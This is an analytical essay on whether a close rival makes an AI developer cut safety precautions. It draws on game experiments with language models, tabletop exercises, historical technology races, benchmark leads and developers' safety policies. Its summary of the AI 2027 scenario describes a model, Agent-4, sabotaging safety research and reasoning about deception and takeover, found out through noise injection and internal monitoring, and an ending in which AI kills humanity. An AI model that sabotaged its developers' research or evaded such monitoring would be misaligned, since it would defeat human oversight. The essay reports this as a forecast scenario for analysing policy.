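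In the same races, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind. It played Unsafe 19.7 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33.1 percent when last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the difference was only three percentage points. When the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed, and it played Unsafe 63.2 percent of the time when in the lead and 50.2 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect the same selection problem as in the human experiment, since players who often choose Unsafe tend to end up in front.

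The description of the executive had a far larger effect than position did. Across the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, switching from the most cautious of six descriptions to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points.

Such models may not understand the game well. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 percent of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22.2 percent of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 16.7 percent of the time. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with neutral letters could also change its later moves, although the game was the same. The stronger models may understand the game better, but nobody has shown that their choices are informed.

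These results are weak evidence about how developers would behave, but they show that players with the same incentives can choose Unsafe rarely or almost always, depending on who they are and what instructions they have. A theory based only on payoffs would not predict this variation.

### A leader two months ahead

Written scenarios can include what the experiments leave out, such as safety teams, governments and ambiguous warning signs, but their writers decide what everyone does. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do most of its research by mid-2027. OpenBrain's nearest foreign rival is the Chinese company DeepCent.

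In September 2027, OpenBrain finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. When researchers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies do better at some safety research, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Tools that monitor Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have the previous model design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable.

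OpenBrain's leaders take the proposal seriously, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The committee hears both sides in October. The chief executive proposes a compromise with more safety training and closer monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

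The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and an AI eventually kills all humans with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down. According to the AI 2027 website's summary, the United States then merges its leading AI projects to give OpenBrain more resources, and outside researchers join the safety work. They switch to a design whose reasoning they can read, and build a superintelligence that obeys senior company and government officials. OpenBrain therefore gets government help during the slowdown, while its rival is catching up.

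The AI Futures Project wrote the racing ending first, because it seemed the most plausible. It then wrote the slowdown ending to show how humans might stay in control from the same starting point. It considers slowing down the better choice but doesn't recommend the rest of that ending as a plan.

This records what a group of forecasters expected, and they already believed that close rivals make developers hurry, so it can't confirm that belief. But it describes a mechanism that the experiments leave out. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's game saw their exact risk on the screen, whereas OpenBrain's leaders have to decide whether there is a problem at all. They could stop on a suspicion if their rival were far behind, but with a close rival, stopping could lose them the lead, so they want proof first, and getting it takes time they are reluctant to give up.

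By September in this scenario, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month pause would also give up nearly nine years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. Even a short lead could therefore contain most of the capability gains that the safety team is worried about.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain dominates the other American companies. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops this assumption because several companies seemed to be competing for first place at the start of 2026. In the new scenario, two American rivals are each only one month behind OpenBrain going into 2027.

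### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments and companies, and facilitators work out what follows from their decisions, so players can do things the designers didn't expect. In one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of the United States, China, and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The designers reviewed 43 games played over four years and report that racing repeatedly destabilised the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity was another recurring theme.

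This evidence supports the claim more than the experiments do, but it is less rigorous. The facilitators were looking back on games that differed in many ways, and they did not compare races between close rivals with races between distant ones. They had also built the exercise to teach people about AI races, so players knew what kind of trouble to expect. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) also reports that AI is advancing too fast for the game's makers to keep up.

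The AI Futures Project runs its own exercise, and one participant has described two sessions. In the first, a competent American government that was very worried about AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the worried and competent government was China's, and the other players behaved roughly as people expect their real counterparts to. The AIs won easily, which the participant attributed partly to China having much less leverage. Two games are weak evidence, but in both, the result depended heavily on whether a government with enough power wanted to slow everyone down.

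In exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation, participants play the senior officials who advise the president on national security. They face a sudden crisis involving advanced AI, discuss options that their staff present, and recommend a response. These exercises can show how a government might treat a leading company, but they can't show how long that company would choose to wait, because no one plays the developers.

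RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes one of these scenarios, in which China has announced a crash programme to develop advanced AI and an American company asks the government for support. Participants had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claims about its own technology were credible. They often favoured investing more money, although the company had an obvious interest in making the race look close.

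## Earlier technology races

Past technology races had real stakes, whereas players in an exercise know that nobody will die if they choose badly. A few of those races bear on how a leader behaves near the finish. The relevant facts in each are how large the lead was, how large the leader thought it was, and what the leader did about safety.

### Building the bomb after Germany gave up

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, began as a race against Nazi Germany. In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, the historian Wellerstein (2015) finds that American fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that German bombs might fall in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that the Germans knew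 as much as the Americans did.

That same month, Germany decided against a crash programme and stopped trying to catch up with the United States. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), German experts expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the workers and raw materials.

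American officials took more than two years to accept this. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was making no real progress. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, replied that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion" while contrary reports remained unexplained. But by June 1944 the secretary of war was using the past tense when he told congressmen about the race with Germany. In November, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Allied mission that searched captured German laboratories, found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to one. Goudsmit later called this evidence irrefutable, in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Wellerstein notes, however, that Goudsmit wanted further confirmation at the time.

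The first bomb test, Trinity, took place eight months after the Strasbourg discovery and ten weeks after Germany surrendered. According to *The Early Days of Pugwash*, the project did not slow down after Hitler's defeat. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory over the news about Germany. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He had already suspected that the Germans would not be first, but Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, quotes him as saying that he had kept working in case they found a shortcut.

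*Rotblat Account* reports that the other scientists' most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. Groves had told him over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat asked to leave, the laboratory's intelligence chief insisted that he keep his reasons to himself, so he couldn't try to persuade anyone else to leave.

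The Manhattan Project fits poorly with the fifth premise, that close rivals shrink the leader's delay. Nobody else was near a bomb in the winter of 1944–45. The Soviet Union first tested one in August 1949, almost four years earlier than American experts had expected, according to the historian Houghton. So the United States had a four-year lead, believed it was longer, and kept going at full speed. Fear of a close rival had started the project, but by the end other motives were enough to sustain it. One was to end a war that was still killing people every day, which makes the case a poor guide to peacetime. Still, it suggests that a developer that speeds up because of a rival may not slow down when the rival drops out.

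*Principles for the AGI Race*, by the former OpenAI researcher Saunders, draws on Rotblat's departure to propose that anyone racing should write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop, and should keep checking how close the rival is. Groves had required proof that intelligence could hardly provide before Germany's defeat, because failing to find a bomb project doesn't prove that there isn't one.

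### The last days before Trinity

Groves ordered the Trinity test for July 16, 1945, so that President Truman would know whether he had a working bomb when he met Stalin at Potsdam. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), by a Los Alamos historian, shows how this political deadline conflicted with safety and secrecy.

The scientists did take precautions. In May they exploded about 100 tons of TNT laced with radioactive material to study how fallout would spread. They also chose a remote site where it rarely rained, and had 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles ready to evacuate nearby residents. But the last week was rushed. There weren't enough good blocks of explosive for both the bomb and a rehearsal without plutonium, so the chemist George Kistiakowsky spent most of a night drilling into flawed blocks with a dental drill and filling the air gaps with molten explosive. The rehearsal took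 place two days before the test, and its first results suggested the bomb would fail. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, rechecked the data within hours and concluded it would probably work.

Then a storm arrived on the night of the test. Rain could bring concentrated fallout down on a small area, so firing at 4:00 a.m. as planned would have been dangerous. Postponing the test to another day would have meant Truman entered the talks without knowing whether the bomb worked. The leaders kept the date but waited about 90 minutes, until the forecaster called the weather "possible but not ideal". They accepted that the delay would make the test less secret, because more people would be awake to see the flash. Carr judges the safety plan reasonably thorough but, in hindsight, somewhat lacking.

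A deadline can therefore use up a safety margin even when no rival is close to finishing. A product launch or a summit could do the same to an AI developer with a comfortable lead.

### Could the test burn the atmosphere?

The project's scientists had dealt with a much larger danger three years earlier. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the fusion through the whole atmosphere. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) reproduces an interview in which Bethe recalled that J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head Los Alamos, took the question to Compton at once. Bethe meanwhile calculated that the reaction was incredibly unlikely. The physicist Emil Konopinski later did more detailed work at Los Alamos, and Bethe said this settled the matter before Trinity.

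For the fire to spread, fusion would have to heat the air faster than the air lost energy. The physicists calculated that hot air would always radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it, even if nitrogen reacted far more readily than they expected. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their written analysis convincing. In that analysis, the physicists acknowledged that the fire might spread in some more complicated way and recommended further work.

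Nobody seems to have properly calculated the probability of this catastrophe, though people often cite one. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had exceeded a certain limit, and that the calculated chance was slightly below it. Kent gives the limit as three in a million, and Horgan as one in three million. Kent found no basis for such a number in the physicists' analysis. Bethe said that Compton had made it up and that it was far too high.

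If Buck's report is accurate, Compton personally set the limit at a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Kent argues that society should agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should take part in the debate.

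The scientists in this episode are often unfairly described as reckless. They investigated the danger when their fear of Germany was at its height, and Compton reportedly said that Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind. But the check took only a few physicists and some calculations, and it didn't delay the bomb. Since they never had to choose between safety and finishing first, we can't tell from this case what they would have done if the check had needed another year. Saunders would have accepted the Trinity test on the evidence available but opposed it if the chance of doom had been one in a thousand, and expects that AI developers won't have calculations nearly as good.

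### A leader that thought it was behind

In the late 1950s, American experts feared a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that could carry nuclear weapons between continents. The Soviet Union had successfully tested such a missile in August 1957, 15 months before the United States did. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken races, recounts that in 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred of these missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps by 1959. With that many, the Soviets could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

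In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles. The United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". American experts had pressed for a rapid build-up, and an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that officials sidelined doubts from the Army and Navy. The essay suggests that the alarm led to large missile forces about five years sooner. Missiles also left a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

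In the 2013 race model with public information, the leader's safety depends on its actual lead, because everyone knows how large it is. The missile gap shows that a leader can wrongly believe it is behind, in which case it can't decide to use its lead for safety. Rivals can encourage that mistake by boasting, as Khrushchev did. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake progress in AI fairly easily and so push others into chasing something unachievable.

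A missile build-up has no finish line, so it is better evidence of why countries start racing than of how cautious they are in the last steps. Intelligence agencies can also underestimate a rival, as they did when the Soviet Union built its bomb earlier than expected. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that the atomic scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew.

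### Two fatal accidents on the way to the Moon

In the race to land people on the Moon, the leader did stop to fix safety problems. On January 27, 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three American astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The sealed cabin was full of pure oxygen and contained a lot of flammable material, and the crew couldn't open the hatch quickly. NASA, the American space agency, flew no crew for more than 20 months while it redesigned the hatch, replaced much of the flammable material and stopped using pure oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad.

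The Soviet Union had not flown a crew since March 1965, while the United States had flown ten. Its new Soyuz spacecraft had been through three uncrewed launch attempts, and all had gone badly. One spacecraft lost control in orbit, another launch ended in an explosion on the pad, and the third spacecraft came back with a hole burned in its heat shield. The Soviets nevertheless launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1 on April 23, 1967. A solar panel failed to open, controllers cut the mission short, and Komarov died the next day when the parachutes failed. (A popular story that engineers had listed 203 faults before the flight rests on weak evidence, but the three failed tests were warning enough.)

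NASA landed a crew on the Moon in July 1969, and the Soviet Union never did. This doesn't show that caution wins races, because the Soviets also had to stop after the Soyuz 1 accident and flew no crew for 18 months. NASA therefore lost little of its lead by halting. American intelligence analysts also thought the Soviets were well behind, and in April 1968 expected them to attempt a landing in late 1971 or 1972. NASA's halt is consistent with the claim that a competitor with a comfortable lead takes more care. The Soviet Union, in flying Soyuz 1, resembles the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model that uses a technology before it is ready.

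NASA took more risk when it seemed it might not be the first to send a crew around the Moon, a nearer goal than landing. In August 1968 it began planning to send Apollo 8 around the Moon that December. The mission succeeded, but it was the first crewed flight of a rocket that had suffered engine failures and violent shaking in its latest test. The lunar lander was late, which left a gap in the schedule, but officials also knew that a Soviet crew might get there first.

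Both countries halted because people had visibly died, and a spacecraft that killed its crew would not have won the race. An AI developer might have to decide whether to halt with only a suspicion that something is wrong, as OpenBrain's leaders do in *AI 2027*.

### Biologists who paused together

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. Berg had already postponed one such experiment himself. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research,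 issued binding rules for its grantees in 1976.

Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium, and several conditions made it easier to keep. The request covered only a few kinds of experiment, so biologists had plenty of other work to do. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until the Asilomar conference. The field was small, and its members knew one another, relied on public grants and published their results, so they had little to gain from a secret experiment. No company was yet selling anything made with these techniques, and coming first brought scientific credit but no power over everyone else.

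Some of these conditions had changed by 1977, when several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. A team in San Francisco used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved DNA. The team had agreed to the rules and its rivals were close, so competition may have led to the breach, though one case doesn't prove it.

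A pause among university scientists did not restrain a secret Soviet project that drew on the same science. During the 1970s the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, although in 1972 it had signed a treaty banning such weapons. *Are you really in a race?* explains that Soviet leaders believed the United States was ahead and would cheat too, when it had already ended its programme.

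The feared dangers of recombinant DNA never appeared, and regulators relaxed the rules within a few years. AI developers might not get such a clear answer about the dangers of their systems from a pause of a few months.

### From past races to AGI

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, uses history to argue against racing. It warns that, as in past arms races, a country may lose or the race may start a war. States have fought preventive wars because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Groups with inside information and something to gain have also exaggerated foreign threats, and the paper likens the technology industry's warnings about China to these cases.

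The third danger, losing control of the technology itself, is new. The paper's history therefore supports its warnings about war and exaggeration better than the claim that a close rival makes a leader skip safety work in the last steps. The paper supports that claim mainly with arguments about incentives. One hopeful precedent it gives is that the United States gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither side wanted the other to have an accident, and the paper argues that the same shared interest should lead states to share ways of keeping AI under control.

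A few selected cases can't establish a rule. Writers remember the Manhattan Project and the missile gap because they were dramatic, and *Are you really in a race?* chose them as cautionary tales about mistaken races. A search for races that turned out well could produce a different list. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a close rival. One took place during a world war, another among academics, and two were contests between governments with huge budgets. They do show that a leader sometimes stops, which refutes the idea that racing always prevents it.

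A deeper objection is that none of these technologies could improve itself. An atomic bomb doesn't help design the next one, so a month's delay in 1945 meant losing about a month of progress. In *AI 2027*, where AI systems do most of the research, a two-month pause would have meant losing years of progress. A leader in that position would find it much harder to stop for 20 months, as NASA did. On this view, the first AGI developer will probably face more pressure than the leaders of earlier races did, though how much more depends on how much AI can speed up its own development.

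## How large the leader's lead is

Outside firms test new AI models and publish the scores, which suggest that in late 2026 no company was more than a few weeks ahead of its closest American rival in released models. These scores help developers judge their rivals better than the United States judged the Soviet Union during the missile-gap scare, when it was ahead but believed it was behind. It is harder to tell whether any company had a larger lead inside its own laboratory.

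### First place on public tests

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability into one Intelligence Index. On October 27 it launched a new version, which placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The next day, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google in first place, although only selected users had access to the model. By November 17 Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was second. Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, followed a day later and was only slightly better than Carbon.

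| Model | Developer | Score | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | October 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | October 27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | October 27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 46 | October 27 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 32 | October 27 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 59 | October 28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | November |

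On October 28 the best models of the three American companies were within two points of one another, and Google then kept first place for less than three weeks. Which company leads also depends on the test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and improving AI itself. But they found it bad at software engineering, which is a large part of AI research. A company can therefore lead overall without leading in the skills that would speed up its next model.

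### How far behind the best Chinese models are

The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. Artificial Analysis places the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind the leader, though in October Moonshot had not yet released its weights (the numbers set by training that make up the model). The best models already available to download were 26 points behind and scored lower than Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

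On the previous version of the index, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model was only 3 points. The new version has harder science tasks, and 60 percent of it comes from tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train for. Either change could have widened the gap. On one set of difficult exam questions, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent. But Kimi came first on a test of tasks done in a computer terminal.

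Such a gap is hard to convert into months. Google gained 9 points in the four weeks between Argon and Carbon. At that rate, a 12-point gap amounts to about five weeks and a 26-point gap to about twelve. Anthropic took roughly seven weeks to gain 7 points, from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2. At Anthropic's rate, the same gaps amount to about three and six months.

The AI Futures Project's August estimate is even longer. It estimated that Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up if American ones paused. This may be partly because a rival can take longer than the leader did to make the same progress. It is easy to look up how long ago the leader had the rival's present capability, but that time equals the lead only if the rival advances as fast as the leader did.

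### Why public rankings mislead

Rankings partly reflect when companies choose to release models. On September 3, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index. Google still hadn't released the flagship model its chief executive had promised for June, but eight weeks later the company ranked first.

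Google can't have been as far behind as it looked, because it must already have been working on Argon, which reached its first users by the end of September. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis found that the model scored 23 points higher than Google's previous model above the small Flash class, which was more than seven months old. Google may have progressed fairly steadily over those months, but outsiders saw all of the progress at once.

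Scores also depend on how much computing power a model uses to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs a tenth as much per task. Depending on the setting, it is 12 points ahead of Kimi's listed score or 11 points behind. Fable 5.2, which ranked first, cost $26.54 a task, compared with $10.04 for Opus 5.5.

Companies have stronger models than the ones they have released. The think tank IFP warns that if a leading company automates its research, its internal models could get further and further ahead of those the public can use. These internal models matter most in the last steps before AGI, and rivals can't see them. A developer might have a large lead without anyone outside knowing, or might hurry because it wrongly suspects that a rival has one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

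### METR's look inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence about internal models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

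Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80 percent of it. By that estimate, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

The estimate is uncertain. METR based its public part on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR says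 this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

Public data give weaker evidence of a speed-up. According to IFP, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. The public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with progress at the same pace before and after. Adding more internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The choice of models explains some of the disagreement, but readers can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

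METR also can't say how much of this extra speed Anthropic uses for safety. It had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic stopped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

If the central estimate is right, AI is helping individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.) Capability grows through better methods and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. For the total to double from two units to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, which is triple what they did before.

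Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and experiments matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour. Doubling that progress therefore takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much labour because researchers find the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

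### What faster progress does to a lead

Suppose a leader is three months ahead and progresses at twice its rival's pace for six months. In that time it makes as much progress as the rival would make in twelve months, while the rival makes six months' worth. The lead grows to 3 + 12 − 6 = 9 months, measured at the rival's pace. In general,

lead after t months = starting lead + (relative speed − 1) × t

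Because METR's estimate is so uncertain, it matters what happens at other speeds:

| Leader's speed relative to its rival | Lead after six months |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3.6 months |
| 1.4 times | 5.4 months |
| 2 times | 9 months |
| 2.9 times | 14.4 months |

The leader with a nine-month lead could pause for nine months before its rival caught up, if the rival's pace didn't change. Comparing past scores would give a lead of only four and a half months, because that is how long ago the leader passed the rival's present capability. The two figures differ because the leader made that progress faster than the rival will.

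But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with OpenAI or Google. If every developer doubles its speed, a three-month lead shrinks to six weeks, because rivals need half the time to catch up. AI that speeds up research can therefore give one developer more time for safety or leave all of them with less, depending on whether the others have it too.

### How a lead leaks away

Suppose that after those six months a senior researcher leaves for the rival, taking everything the leader has learned about training models. If the rival needs one month to train an equally capable model with these methods, the lead falls from nine months to one. The leader can rebuild the lead if its research is still twice as fast, but it has lost eight months that it could have spent on testing.

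A steady leak is worse because it limits the lead however fast the leader moves. If each new method reaches the rival within two months and takes the rival a month to apply, the rival is never more than about three months behind.

Ideas can spread without anyone breaking a rule, because researchers publish papers, give talks and change jobs. Even a hint that an approach works can save a rival months of failed experiments. Anthropic evidently takes this seriously, since it told METR that the redacted information "could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy protects a lead that a developer could use for safety work, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the developer uses the lead that way.

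If the finished model were stolen, the leader could lose both its lead and its advantage in research speed. If Cotra is right about how much current models help researchers, a thief with enough computing power would also be able to automate research with the model.

In distillation, a rival sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This doesn't require stealing anything from the leader's computers. The rival can then reach a similar standard more cheaply, because the stronger model's developer has already done the difficult work of producing good answers. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one American official saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

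A rival can distil only a model it can query, so a developer is better protected if it keeps its best model internal. The rival also learns the model's answers but not how the developer trained it, so distillation helps the rival catch up more than it helps it overtake. Distillation could therefore reduce a leader's commercial advantage but still leave the leader well ahead in the final training steps.

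Governments could slow some of these leaks. IFP recommends that American agencies help companies counter distillation, agree on security guidelines for protecting model weights, and tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. More computing power would also widen a lead, because a developer could run more experiments and more copies of its AI researchers.

### Whether there is a finish line

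All these measures of a lead assume that developers are pursuing the same goal and that it matters who reaches it first. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will take much longer to change how they work, and that the pace of that change will determine how fast AI affects the world. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where someone can check the answer, such as mathematics, and open-ended ones.

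If they are right, there may be no single first AGI. One company's model might match experts in programming, and another's might match experts in law or management some years later. The October index fits this picture, since six models each led at least one of its nine tests. A developer two weeks behind would lose little by finishing its safety tests, because hospitals and banks would take years to adopt the new model. The fifth premise, that close rivals shrink the leader's delay, would then be much weaker, at least for developers who believed this.

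The usual reply is recursive self-improvement. A developer's own researchers can start using a new model the day it works, so slow adoption elsewhere doesn't delay the next model. If each model speeds up research further, a small lead can become enormous before the rest of the economy has changed much. In the earlier example, if the leader's pace rises from twice its rival's to four times for the next six months, its lead grows from 9 months to 27. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of the current acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year.

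That extrapolation could easily fail. By Cotra's own reasoning, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without humans, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might. IFP says that even full automation might only continue the present trend, or that skill on checkable tasks might not transfer to messier ones.

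Some evidence suggests that AI can do open-ended work. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an unsolved problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. However, the models still had a score to aim for, and deciding which problems deserve years of work is a harder test of judgment.

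Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. Their argument is strong against the idea that someone wins on a particular day, but weaker against the danger of losing control, because a model that escapes its developer doesn't depend on customers adopting it.

To pull far ahead, a company would have to automate its research well before its rivals did. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, according to IFP. If the two companies reach that point within weeks of each other, the first will have little time to test its systems before the other catches up.

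## What developers have promised and done when rivals were close

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development would turn into a race that left too little time for safety precautions. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

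In the 2013 race model, the leader limits its precautions because the second team would otherwise overtake it. If the second team stops racing and lends its staff and computers to the leader, the leader can take every precaution, unless a third team is also close. A promise like OpenAI's would therefore do a lot of good if developers kept it.

But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how likely it was to succeed. If two companies each believed they were slightly ahead, both would carry on. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have influence, which gave it a reason not to step aside.

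In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that leave the promise out (Euronews, 2026). Earlier that month Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. If developers believed that the winner would share, they would have less to fear from losing, which is what low enmity means in the race models. But unlike the old promise, a commitment to share doesn't require anyone to stop. The old promise's two-year condition might soon have applied if AI research is fully automated by 2028, as leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic expect.

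### Lower safeguards when a rival has lower ones

OpenAI added a different kind of clause to its policy on severe risks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The policy covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In each area it defines a High level of capability, which makes existing dangers significantly worse, and a Critical level, which creates a new kind of severe danger. If another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

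- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it appeared. The reasoning behind the clause is sound for some dangers. Strict safeguards on one chatbot achieve little once criminals can get the same help from another. The reasoning is much weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second uncontrolled system adds danger even if one already exists.

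Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on an invented 10-point scale, and a rival releases a dangerous system with safeguards that rate 3. OpenAI could then lower its safeguards to just above 3, and so could any other developer with the same clause. If the rival later dropped to 1, they could all lower theirs again. The least careful developer would set the minimum for everyone, and the main obstacle would be that each company must first judge for itself that the overall risk hadn't risen.

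However, OpenAI can invoke the clause only after it confirms that a rival has developed or released such a system, which would be difficult if the rival kept the system to itself. The clause is evidence that OpenAI expected less careful competitors to put pressure on its safeguards, but it doesn't let OpenAI cut its tests short just because a rival is two weeks from finishing.

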